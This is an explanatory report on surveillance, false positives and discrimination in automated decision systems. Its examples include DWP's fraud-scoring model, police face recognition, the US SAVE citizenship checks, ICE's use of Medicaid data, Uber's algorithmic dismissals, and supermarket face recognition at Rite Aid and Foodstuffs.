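# Surveillance, false positives and discrimination in automated decision systems

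## How monitoring and scoring systems reach a decision

Automated decision systems are computer programs that organisations use to make decisions about people or to select people for staff to review. A benefits office may use one to find claims that are probably wrong, a police force to find wanted people in a crowd, and a landlord to choose among tenants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, also lists employers, courts, insurance companies and social media platforms as users. Some systems use machine learning, and others use a few fixed rules. *Understanding algorithmic decision-making* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2019) notes that human involvement also varies, and that fully automated systems have none.

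Public bodies have a reason to want such tools. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent £311.2 billion on benefits and State Pension in 2025-26 and overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion of it, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Staff cannot examine every claim in depth, so the department has to choose which ones to check. Software that chooses better than chance saves money and spares honest claimants a check. Critics object that operators gather too much personal data and that the software wrongly picks out some people, who may come disproportionately from certain groups.

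### One request, from form to payment

*Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record that DWP released in December 2025, outlines one such system, which scores requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age with little or no income. New claimants wait some weeks for their first payment, and those who cannot wait may ask for an advance, which they later repay. According to the record, DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion.

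When someone asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system passes details of the claim to the model in real time; DWP does not say which details. The model is a "supervised" classifier, which means that its developers supplied past requests, each marked with its outcome, and an algorithm identified which features of a claim were associated with fraud. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* says that the algorithm makes its predictions "without being explicitly programmed by a human". It can also reproduce the habits of past decision-makers, because it learned from their decisions.

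For each new request, the model produces a score, which is an estimated probability of fraud. Someone has to choose a threshold above which a request counts as high risk, and this means judging how many wrong flags to accept for each right one. DWP gives no figure for its threshold. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields in the transparency record from which the department had withheld details. The department says the details could help fraudsters, which is plausible for some of them, but without them outsiders cannot check much of the decision process.

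The model flags any request that scores above the threshold, which means a member of staff should review it before DWP pays any money. The reviewer does not see the score or learn that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so a reviewer cannot assume that every request in the queue is suspect. These precautions are sensible because people tend to defer to software when they know it has flagged a case.

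DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same tool, reports a median delay of one day for flagged requests that the reviewer approves, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control picked out. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took. If the reviewer declines a request, the claimant gets no advance but may appeal or ask again, and the claim for Universal Credit itself continues separately. DWP's most senior official told MPs in a letter that reviewers had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025, in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*).

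Official descriptions of such a chain need careful reading. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and how many of those referrals officials had upheld. DWP gave neither figure and replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That is consistent with its use of the advances model only if an official's pre-payment review does not count as a fraud investigation. Asking what happens to a person after a flag is usually more informative than asking whether "AI" makes the decision.

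### Identification, risk scoring and data matching

The advances model is a risk-scoring system that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent, based on its resemblance to earlier requests. DWP is testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

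Identification systems, by contrast, check whether a person is someone on a list. In live police face recognition, a camera captures a passer-by, and software turns the face into a string of numbers. The software then compares that string with those for every face on a watchlist, a set of images of people the police want to find. The score measures how closely two faces resemble each other, not how dangerous or dishonest anyone is. If it passes the threshold, an officer receives an alert and decides whether to stop the person. The typical error is mistaking one person for another.

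Data matching by fixed rules compares two records about the same person and flags the case if they disagree, which requires no prediction. For example, a one-line rule would flag a claimant whose Universal Credit form shows no other benefit when DWP's own payment records show one. DWP estimates that it overpaid £62 million in 2025-26 because income from other benefits was not taken into account, and the National Audit Office argues that better use of data the department already holds could greatly reduce such overpayments. The case for automating these checks is strong, and the extra intrusion seems small.

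Matching can also use data from well outside one department's files. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, describes "eligibility verification notices", which DWP can use to require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and meet set indicators. The notices do not name individuals, and the bank returns information on whichever accounts fit. How far the government will go with checks on bank accounts is uncertain. Lynch (2026), in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*, relayed reports that the Chancellor had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people who apply for Universal Credit.

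Fixed rules are easier to explain than a trained model but not reliably safer, and some of the best-known failures involved no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked fortnightly figures, it spread the year's income evenly. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then properly claimed benefits for six months without any income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which the person earned nothing, so the honest reports from those fortnights look false. Michigan's MiDAS software, which was used from 2013 to accuse unemployed workers of fraud, relied partly on similar averaging.

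### Counting right and wrong flags

The operator has to define what the system is meant to detect before anyone can count its mistakes. Not all incorrect claims are fraudulent. The National Audit Office attributes £6.8 billion of DWP's overpayments in 2025-26 to suspected fraud, £2.0 billion to claimants' innocent errors and £1.1 billion to errors by officials. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that claims at risk of being incorrect can also include those on which DWP pays too little. A flag on an underpaid claimant is correct if the system is meant to detect errors, but a false positive if it is meant to detect fraud.

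A hypothetical system checks 1,000 claims for errors of any kind, and 100 of the claims contain one. It flags 150 claims, 60 of them correctly.

| | Claim contains an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a flag on someone who does not have the trait sought, and a false negative is a person who has the trait and gets no flag. The true positives and true negatives are the cases that the system sorted correctly. Four rates follow from these counts:

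- The base rate is the share of all claims that contain an error: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that contain an error: 60 of 150, or 40%. The other 60% is the false discovery rate.
- The detection rate is the share of claims with an error that the system flags: 60 of 100, or 60%. Technical papers often use the names "recall" or "true positive rate".
- The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the system flags anyway: 90 of 900, or 10%.

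People often confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate. The 90 wrongly flagged claimants are 10% of everyone whose claim was correct, which is the false positive rate, and 60% of everyone flagged, which is the false discovery rate. A vendor who quotes the 10% and a critic who quotes the 60% may both be right. The gap widens as the trait gets rarer. Raising the threshold would normally reduce false positives but increase false negatives.

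An operator that checks only the flagged claims can work out its precision but not its detection rate, since it never finds the errors that it missed. For that it needs a random control sample: cases chosen by chance, which staff check in the same way as flagged ones. DWP does send reviewers a random selection of requests that the model rated low risk, and it combines them with high-risk ones to form a comparison sample. On that basis it calls the model 2.9 times as effective as random selection at finding fraudulent requests. (For the invented system the equivalent figure is four, since 40% of its flags are right and 10% of all claims contain an error.)

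The ratio is good evidence that the model does better than chance, but it doesn't show what proportion of flags are correct. A threefold improvement could mean that 3% of flags are correct, if 1% of requests are fraudulent, or that 60% are, if 20% of requests are fraudulent. Schofield acknowledged that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests.

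DWP counts a flag as correct when the reviewer refuses the payment. This definition is practical, but it measures how often reviewers agree with the model. If a reviewer wrongly refuses an honest claimant, the flag still counts as correct.

### What a false positive costs

False positive rates count every error equally, although the consequences for the person vary widely. In a fraud check, a wrong flag may mean a day's delay, a demand for documents or a suspended payment, and the harm depends on how badly the person needs the money that week. When a false positive leads to a police stop, the harm is immediate. An officer questions and perhaps detains an innocent person in public, and a later apology does not undo that. When a funder uses software to screen out ineligible grant applications, a false positive means that an eligible applicant is refused. The applicant may never learn why, and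 the funder may have given the money to others by the time an appeal succeeds.

Some systems flag people in order to help them. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that reads the messages Universal Credit claimants send to their case managers and predicts which ones may indicate a risk of harm. A false positive takes a case manager a few minutes to check, but a false negative could leave someone in danger without a prompt answer, so it makes sense to accept many false positives. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that the training data contained 53,635 urgent messages and 5.35 million others, or roughly one urgent message in a hundred. DWP gives the model only the text of the message, without context, to limit the sensitive information exposed to the tool, and accepts that this may make some predictions inaccurate.

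### The vocabulary of discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a trait. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people who share such a trait at a particular disadvantage and the operator cannot justify it. A proxy is an input that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in flags, errors or outcomes, and is not necessarily unlawful or unjust.

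The advances model shows why these terms need to stay separate. DWP found that in 2024-25 the model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, then looked into the model. It reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that classified information shared by DWP had satisfied it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model".

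Both findings can be true. Some other input may vary with nationality and act as a proxy for it, though outsiders cannot test this guess while the inputs are secret. The model may also be responding to a real difference in fraud between the two groups, since reviewers refused their flagged requests at almost the same rate.

DWP classes nationality as a non-protected characteristic, even though the Equality Act's definition of race expressly includes it. Of the nine protected characteristics, the department measured disparities only for age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. It lacked the data for the others because fewer than 70% of the claimants flagged by the model had given a usable answer to the optional equality questions.

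## How monitoring and scoring extend a government's control

Even a system that made no mistakes would change what its operator can do to people. An assessor should therefore ask what the government can do now that it could not do before, before examining error rates. Often the new power comes from a routine change that needs no public announcement, such as a cheaper search or a link between two databases.

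### Watching becomes cheap enough to cover everyone

The cost of police wages used to limit surveillance. Following one person around the clock takes a team of officers, so the police needed a reason to choose that person. With face recognition, checking each additional face costs almost nothing, and the operator needs no reason to check any particular one. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract in which a city police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

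British police use live face recognition on a smaller scale, but their use is growing fast. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported in 2025 that police in England and Wales had scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and had deployed camera vans at least 256 times, up from 63. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten more vans for seven police forces, and in January 2026 it promised enough to bring the total to 50. The Metropolitan Police has also tried cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, south London.

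The government justifies live facial recognition as a way to catch wanted people. In *Live Facial Recognition technology to catch high-harm offenders* (2025), the Home Office credited the technology with 580 arrests in London over twelve months, including 52 of registered sex offenders who had broken their conditions. The Metropolitan Police cites polling in which more than 80% of Londoners supported the use of the technology. The force also says that the software immediately deletes the face data of passers-by who match nobody on the watchlist. If so, the system is much less intrusive than one that records where everyone went.

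The operator can change those safeguards, however, without buying new equipment. The same cameras can run a watchlist of murder suspects or one of people who attended a demonstration. A system's reach therefore depends more on the rules about who may go on the list and what data the police keep than on the number of vans.

### Joining databases: the SAVE citizenship checks

Governments have long held a great deal of information about people, but much of it sat in separate offices that could not easily search each other's files. Joining the files lets officials answer questions that no single office could. The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE), run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is a recent American example. For decades, officials used it mainly to check the immigration status of people who applied for public benefits. It was of little use for checking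 voters, because election officials had to pay for each search and needed the person's immigration number, which voter registration does not collect.

In 2025 DHS linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans. It also dropped the fee and let states upload their entire voter rolls. According to a government court filing quoted in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the new version has verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens.

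Reporters from ProPublica and The Texas Tribune used officials' emails to work out how the errors arise. SAVE first checks the person's citizenship in Social Security records, which are often out of date for people born abroad because many got their Social Security number well before they became citizens. If the record shows a noncitizen, DHS searches other databases for a newer record, but it can struggle to match the person to the right file. DHS could not search some of the most accurate citizenship records, which it holds itself, because searching them requires the person's immigration number. The typical false positive is therefore a naturalised citizen. A DHS official told activists on a video call that his team had tested and deployed the new tool in two weeks, and that he was "kind of proud of it".

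The same investigation gathered results from counties in Texas and Missouri. FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026) covers Utah, where officials used SAVE only for 71,314 voters whose citizenship they could not confirm from driving licence records.

| Place | Flagged by SAVE | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | 8,836 | Staff review left 486 unconfirmed; the state eventually confirmed one noncitizen, who had not voted |
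| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 remained on the state's revised list |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 33 remained on the revised list |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 had already proved their citizenship to another state agency |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 proved that they were citizens; 14 had stated on their forms that they were not; 58 unresolved |

Counts like Denton's are minimums, because a citizen who ignores the letter or never receives it is not counted as an error. Across 97 Texas counties, the reporters could confirm that more than 5% of flagged voters were citizens. In a later study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, SAVE flagged 0.018% of voters, and 22% of those flagged turned out to be citizens (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*). The center thinks the true share is probably higher.

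Together, those two percentages mean that SAVE wrongly flagged about four of every 100,000 voters it checked. That rate is very low overall, but it must be considerably higher among naturalised citizens, because they are a small part of the electorate and most of the errors fall on them.

The consequences of being flagged depended on the state. Missouri told county officials to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote before anyone had confirmed the results. Texas sent its lists to the counties and told clerks to demand proof of citizenship and remove people who did not reply. Brian Broderick, whose division at DHS oversees SAVE, said it was up to the states to decide how to use the data. The Texas secretary of state's office said it had not reviewed the results because it is not an investigative agency. Each office defended its own part in the process, while Sofia Minotti of Denton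 County, who had been a citizen for years, had to prove her citizenship to stay on the roll.

There is a real case for SAVE. Election officials in many states had long wanted better access to federal citizenship data, and the tool found people who were not entitled to vote, including the 14 in Denton County whom election staff had registered by mistake. The Bipartisan Policy Center considers it useful for confirming that someone is a citizen, but not for proving that someone isn't. The Trump administration's Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that blocking the system "makes it harder to detect ineligible voters" and damages public confidence in elections.

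A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026, after finding that it pooled and disclosed personal data in ways that broke the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act. In September the Supreme Court let it resume for the time being, with three justices dissenting. The groups that brought the case complained that the government had still not published an error rate.

### Data collected for one purpose and used for another

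People give their details to Social Security so that they can work and draw a pension, but SAVE uses those details to check whether they may vote. Broderick told a conference that DHS also refers flagged voters for possible criminal investigation, since it is a crime to claim citizenship falsely when registering. A clerk who only wants an accurate voter roll may therefore start a criminal inquiry. Such inquiries can produce few cases. Fifield (2026), in *Inside Trump’s Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters*, quotes an email from a senior federal prosecutor in Minnesota, where investigators working on noncitizen voting had subpoenaed records on about 130 people and referred one for prosecution.

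Immigration enforcement also uses health data. People who join Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, have to give a home address. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, wants those addresses. It uses ELITE, an app made by the data analytics company Palantir. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reports that the app maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* adds that the score draws on data from the health department and other agencies. The score estimates only whether someone lives at an address, not whether that person may lawfully be deported.

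ICE has an understandable interest in accurate addresses, which should mean fewer visits to the wrong house. In December 2025, a federal judge accepted part of this argument and allowed health officials to share basic details about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, reports that in January the officials improperly shared data about millions of people, and ICE passed it on to Palantir. The judge paused the sharing in late May, and the states learned about Palantir's copy only through later court filings. Palantir says it has purged the data. Establishing what agents did with data they already received is much harder for a court than stopping further transfers.

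ICE's controls on access also look weak. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that recruits could use ELITE before they had passed background checks, and that the government had never published the privacy assessment the law requires. Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir is designing another platform, ImmigrationOS, to "track immigrants' movements" under a $30 million contract. Some of the harm may never appear in these systems' records. For example, an immigrant who suspects that a clinic's paperwork could reach ICE may stop seeing a doctor.

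### Suspicion that starts from a profile

Risk scoring searches a whole population for people who resemble past offenders or depart from what the designers consider normal, whereas a traditional investigation starts with an act or a report of one. *Coded Injustice* (Amnesty International, 2024) describes how this works in Denmark, where the authority Udbetaling Danmark pays pensions, child benefits and housing support. With its partner ATP, a pension institution, it used up to 60 algorithmic models to select claimants for fraud checks. The models drew on linked public records about residence, movements, citizenship, place of birth and family relationships.

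One model, "Really Single", was meant to predict whether people who claimed benefits as single had a partner. Among other things, it looked for "unusual" living patterns, a term that Amnesty found had no clear definition. Grandparents who share a home with their grandchildren could count as unusual, as could a couple who live apart for work. Another model, "Model Abroad", picked out claimants with strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Someone who fits such a profile cannot avoid suspicion by behaving honestly, because the profile is based on living arrangements or foreign ties.

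Amnesty relied on interviews, official documents and partial information about the models. These sources are good evidence of what data the authority used and how frightened some claimants were, but they cannot show how often the models were wrong. Udbetaling Danmark replied that its data collection was "legally grounded" and rejected Amnesty's suggestion that the system might amount to social scoring, which European law bans.

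A government can also fairly answer that it needs some way to choose which claims to check. If DWP's advances model beats random selection by as much as the department says, choosing at random would mean checking many more honest people for each fraud found. This is a good argument for targeting in general, but it does not show that it is acceptable to target people based on their family life or foreign ties.

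### Software that reads messages and files

The systems described so far mostly work with faces, names, dates and addresses. Much of what governments hold is ordinary writing, such as emails, case notes and interview records, and until recently a person had to read it to know what it meant. An analyst who reads one message every twenty seconds would need more than 5,500 hours, or about three working years, to read a million messages. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can do a first reading of them quickly and cheaply.

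Unlike a keyword search, a language model can pick out a message about a planned march that never uses the word "march", translate it, and combine it with notes from other agencies in a one-page summary of its author. DWP already scans claimants' messages for signs of a risk of harm, and scanning for signs of political anger instead would technically be a small change. The errors are also harder to see than a false match between two faces. A summary may leave out the one sentence that explains a suspicious payment, and an officer who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission.

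There is little public evidence yet on how well governments' systems of this kind work. The best-known dispute is about which uses of its models a developer will permit. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to drop its limits on military use of its models. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* says that the Pentagon wanted them for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for the company and called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

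Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, not whether it may use AI to watch Americans. A supplier's refusal is also a fairly weak safeguard. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out that even the California ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another provider, which may not object.

### Evidence on protest, repression and self-censorship

Evidence that a government has acquired a power does not show that the power changes political life. Most of the careful measurement of such changes comes from China. Police there buy more face recognition where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison would be misleading and could make the technology look like a cause of protests.

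Beraja and colleagues matched 9,267 protests, political demands and threats that news media had reported between 2014 and 2020 with local police purchases from a database of nearly three million government contracts. Where unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases of face recognition were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the following quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

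For the second step, the researchers needed a cause of unrest that the police do not control, so they used the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, some local weather conditions make it more likely to break out locally too. The researchers tested whether the same protest-friendly weather produced less unrest where police had already bought more face recognition. In their main estimate, a one-standard-deviation rise in protest-friendly weather went with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest where police had an average stock of the technology, and 0.69 where the stock was one standard deviation larger, a reduction of about a quarter. A larger combined stock of face recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

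AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not show a similar pattern, which suggests that the result is not simply due to better government in places with more of this technology. Past unrest did not explain the result either. But police purchases, unlike the weather, are not close to random, and a force that invests in face recognition may also be cracking down in ways that nobody recorded. The estimate is also rather imprecise, so the true effect could be much smaller than a quarter. A contract shows that police bought the software, but not whether they used it to arrest organisers or whether people stayed at home because they feared it would identify them. The researchers do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

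The effect could also spread abroad through exports. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49% more software and were three times as likely to start exporting.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that a dictator who cannot identify opponents has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example by spending on public services. With information from surveillance, the dictator can arrest the opponents and spend less on everybody else. Xu tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in counties that got surveillance systems with changes in other counties over the same period. Security spending and arrests of activists rose, and the provision of public goods fell. The method assumes that, without surveillance, both groups of counties would have changed in the same way. That assumption fails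 if officials installed the systems first where they already expected trouble.

Fewer protests and more arrests would be consistent with the police detaining organisers before a protest starts. A lack of protests is therefore not proof that surveillance does no harm.

Surveillance may also control people without any arrests, because people who think they are being watched behave differently. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, find that monitoring in China increases everyday compliance with the authorities, but that the effect fades as people get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examines surveillance by a democracy, using monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views fell by roughly a fifth after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American internet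 surveillance. Comparison groups of other articles showed no similar drop, so a general decline in Wikipedia reading is an unlikely explanation. But page views cannot show why people stayed away, and people who avoid an article may still be willing to protest.

None of these studies shows that a camera van in Croydon reduces dissent in Britain, where courts and newspapers can expose abuses and voters can remove a government. The Chinese findings suggest what the tools can do when such restraints are weak. A system usually outlasts the government that bought it, so an assessor should consider what it could do under weaker restraints, even when the present operator is trustworthy.

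### Questions that reveal a system's reach

An assessor can learn most of this from a handful of questions, preferably with the answers in writing.

- Who is covered? A system may check only suspects, or everyone who claims a benefit, or everyone who walks down a street. It may also hold data on people who never dealt with the agency, such as a claimant's relatives.
- What is linked? Ask for every database by name, including those of contractors, and how quickly each one records a change such as naturalisation.
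- Who may search it? The number of people with accounts is a good start. Then ask whether the system logs each search and whether anybody reads the logs.
- What may it later be used for? A limit in legislation is harder to remove than one in an internal policy, and some systems have neither.
- Who can switch it off? If only the operator can, the other answers are promises. If a court or regulator can, ask what would happen to the copies.

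## How monitoring and scoring extend a firm's control over workers and customers

A firm cannot arrest anyone or remove anyone from the voter roll, and people who dislike how it treats them can usually take their work or money elsewhere. That freedom to leave is the main check on how a firm uses the information it gathers. The check is weak when people badly need the job or the flat, and it may fail when the next firm they try uses the same software.

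A supervisor on foot sees only a little of each worker's day, but an app that assigns the work can record nearly all of it. A ride-hailing company knows where its drivers are, which trips they turn down and how passengers rate them. It also decides how those records affect a driver's score, and the score can affect which trips the driver gets and at what price. Drivers see only the result, so someone who doesn't know how many refusals are too many may accept badly paid trips to be safe. The company can therefore change drivers' behaviour without giving an order. A warehouse operator can set the pace of work in a similar way by using scanners that time each item.

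A Dutch court ruled that Uber drivers were employees. The court's reasons included Uber's algorithmic management and the disciplining effect of its ratings, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. In January 2026 an appeal court declined to treat all the drivers as employees, so this kind of control does not by itself give a driver an employee's protections.

### Automatic dismissal at Uber and Ola

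Uber has a legitimate reason to look for fraud, since a driver who fakes trips takes money from the company and perhaps work from honest drivers. The dispute is about how Uber treats the drivers its software flags. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes drivers whom Uber accused of irregular trips or of using software to manipulate its app. Uber dismissed them without further explanation and denied them an appeal. In April 2021 a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to reinstate them, though the court had heard only the drivers' side because Uber did not appear.

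Two years later, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases brought against Uber and its rival Ola, this time after hearing both sides. European data protection law gives people extra rights when a decision about them is solely automated. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the software's results, and the lower court had agreed. Turner (2023), a barrister, reports that the appeal judges thought these reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act" and therefore treated the decisions as solely automated.

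A practical test of human review is how often it changes the outcome. If reviewers almost never overturn a flag, either the software is nearly perfect or the reviewers are not checking its flags carefully.

The judgments covered more than dismissals. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre lists ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings and "fraud probability scores" among the decisions that met the legal test. According to ADCU, a drivers' union whose members brought the cases, Uber had to disclose the factors behind a dismissal and their approximate weights. Both companies objected that explanations would expose their trade secrets. TaxiPoint reports that the court found this objection entirely disproportionate to the effect of unexplained dismissal on workers.

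Winning in court did not get the drivers an explanation quickly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply in the case of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day. The rulings dealt with review and explanation and did not settle whether the drivers had cheated. While Uber withheld its reasons, nobody outside the company could tell whether the flags were false positives.

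### Monitoring, output and stress

Firms usually justify monitoring by its results, but the evidence is mixed. One of the better studies in its favour, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), examined 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. Theft fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7%, which was worth far more than the stolen money. Most of the improvement seems to have come from existing staff changing their behaviour.

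*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) pooled 94 samples covering about 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitored workers reported somewhat more stress. Workers had better attitudes where the employer monitored openly and less invasively.

The two findings are compatible, because the restaurant software looked for one specific kind of misconduct, and an average across many types of monitoring can hide a few that work well. An employer who cites the restaurant study to justify recording everything staff do is claiming more than the study found.

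### Facial recognition in shops: Rite Aid and Foodstuffs

Supporters of watching customers argue that it helps prevent theft and protect shop workers. Foodstuffs North Island, which franchises more than 300 supermarkets in New Zealand, has put facial recognition in some of them. In those stores, repeat offenders committed 58% of recorded crime between 2023 and 2025, according to the company's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The company also says that police do not attend thefts worth less than NZ$1,000. Guards can try to remember faces, but a guard who knows an offender may be off duty when that person returns.

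Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had similar aims when it used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, alleges that the company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" on its watchlist. The list grew to tens of thousands of people, and many of the images were blurred stills or photographs from employees' phones. Rite Aid never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, even though the supplier disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification in the contract.

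The system then made obvious errors. In five days it produced more than 900 alerts for a single image, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another image, which staff uploaded in the Bronx, led to more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99% of them from around Los Angeles. Most watchlist entries instructed staff to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Staff followed customers, searched them and accused them of theft in front of their families. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* mentions a search of an 11-year-old girl.

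In a separate summary, the FTC says that false positives were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones. The agency cannot give an overall error rate because Rite Aid did not track wrong alerts. No court tested the allegations. Rite Aid settled in December 2023 and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security. The Record reports that the company disputed the allegations and called the system a "pilot program" in a "limited" number of stores.

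Foodstuffs ran a much more careful trial in 25 supermarkets from February to September 2024, and New Zealand's privacy commissioner conducted an inquiry alongside it. The differences are mostly in the rules around the software. The table's Rite Aid column gives the FTC's allegations.

| | Rite Aid | Foodstuffs trial |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist | As many as staff could add | People whom staff linked to seriously harmful behaviour; no under-18s |
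| Reach of one entry | Stores across the country | One store |
| Response to an alert | Usually to approach the person | Two trained staff first had to confirm the match |
| Customers' knowledge | The company kept the system secret | 67% of surveyed customers knew about it |
| Records of wrong alerts | No reliable record | Records with gaps |

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the cameras scanned about 226 million faces, many of them repeatedly, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these, or 69%. A shopper might expect a higher share, since the system's threshold was 90% at first and 92.5% later. The Office describes that threshold as the "likelihood of the images matching", but a resemblance score does not measure the share of alerts that will be correct.

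Staff checks caught most of the wrong alerts from supermarket facial recognition. According to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025), staff approached nine people who had been mistaken for someone on the watchlist, and asked two of them to leave. About half of all alerts led to an approach, and roughly one approach in a hundred was to the wrong person.

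That figure depends on the stores' notes, which were poor. When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island reported one misidentification and four cases in which it had established the customer's identity only after speaking to them. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critic, Sagen, goes through the inquiry's full report and counts 117 potential failures of the checking process. In 104 of these, the notes did not make clear whether the match was right or whether staff had approached the person. Some of these cases may be missing notes rather than mistakes, so 117 is an upper limit and probably far too high. Given the poor records, though, the true total could still be well above nine.

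Foodstuffs paid an analytics firm, Scarlatti, to measure the benefit of its facial recognition trial. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* reports Scarlatti's estimate that serious harm fell by 16%, which means the stores avoided about 100 incidents such as assaults and abuse. Scarlatti later estimated that serious harm fell by 13% and shoplifting by 23% over the whole period from the start of the trial to July 2026. These gains are worthwhile if they are real. But the original plan was to compare the trial stores with stores that lacked the technology, and Sagen points out that those other stores gradually stopped reporting properly. The evaluation then had to rely more on changes over time, which may have had other causes.

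If its figures are taken at face value, the trial prevented about eleven serious incidents for each person whom staff wrongly approached. The commissioner concluded that the trial was lawful and that its safeguards had reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one. He had recommended the trial himself, and his office had advised on the safeguards, so he was not entirely detached. His conclusion still seems reasonable for this trial, but it has one large gap. He could not rule out that the software, which its developers had not trained on New Zealand's population, made more errors for Māori and Pacific people. Consumer NZ complained in *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* that the company had collected no evidence on whether its use of the system was racially discriminatory.

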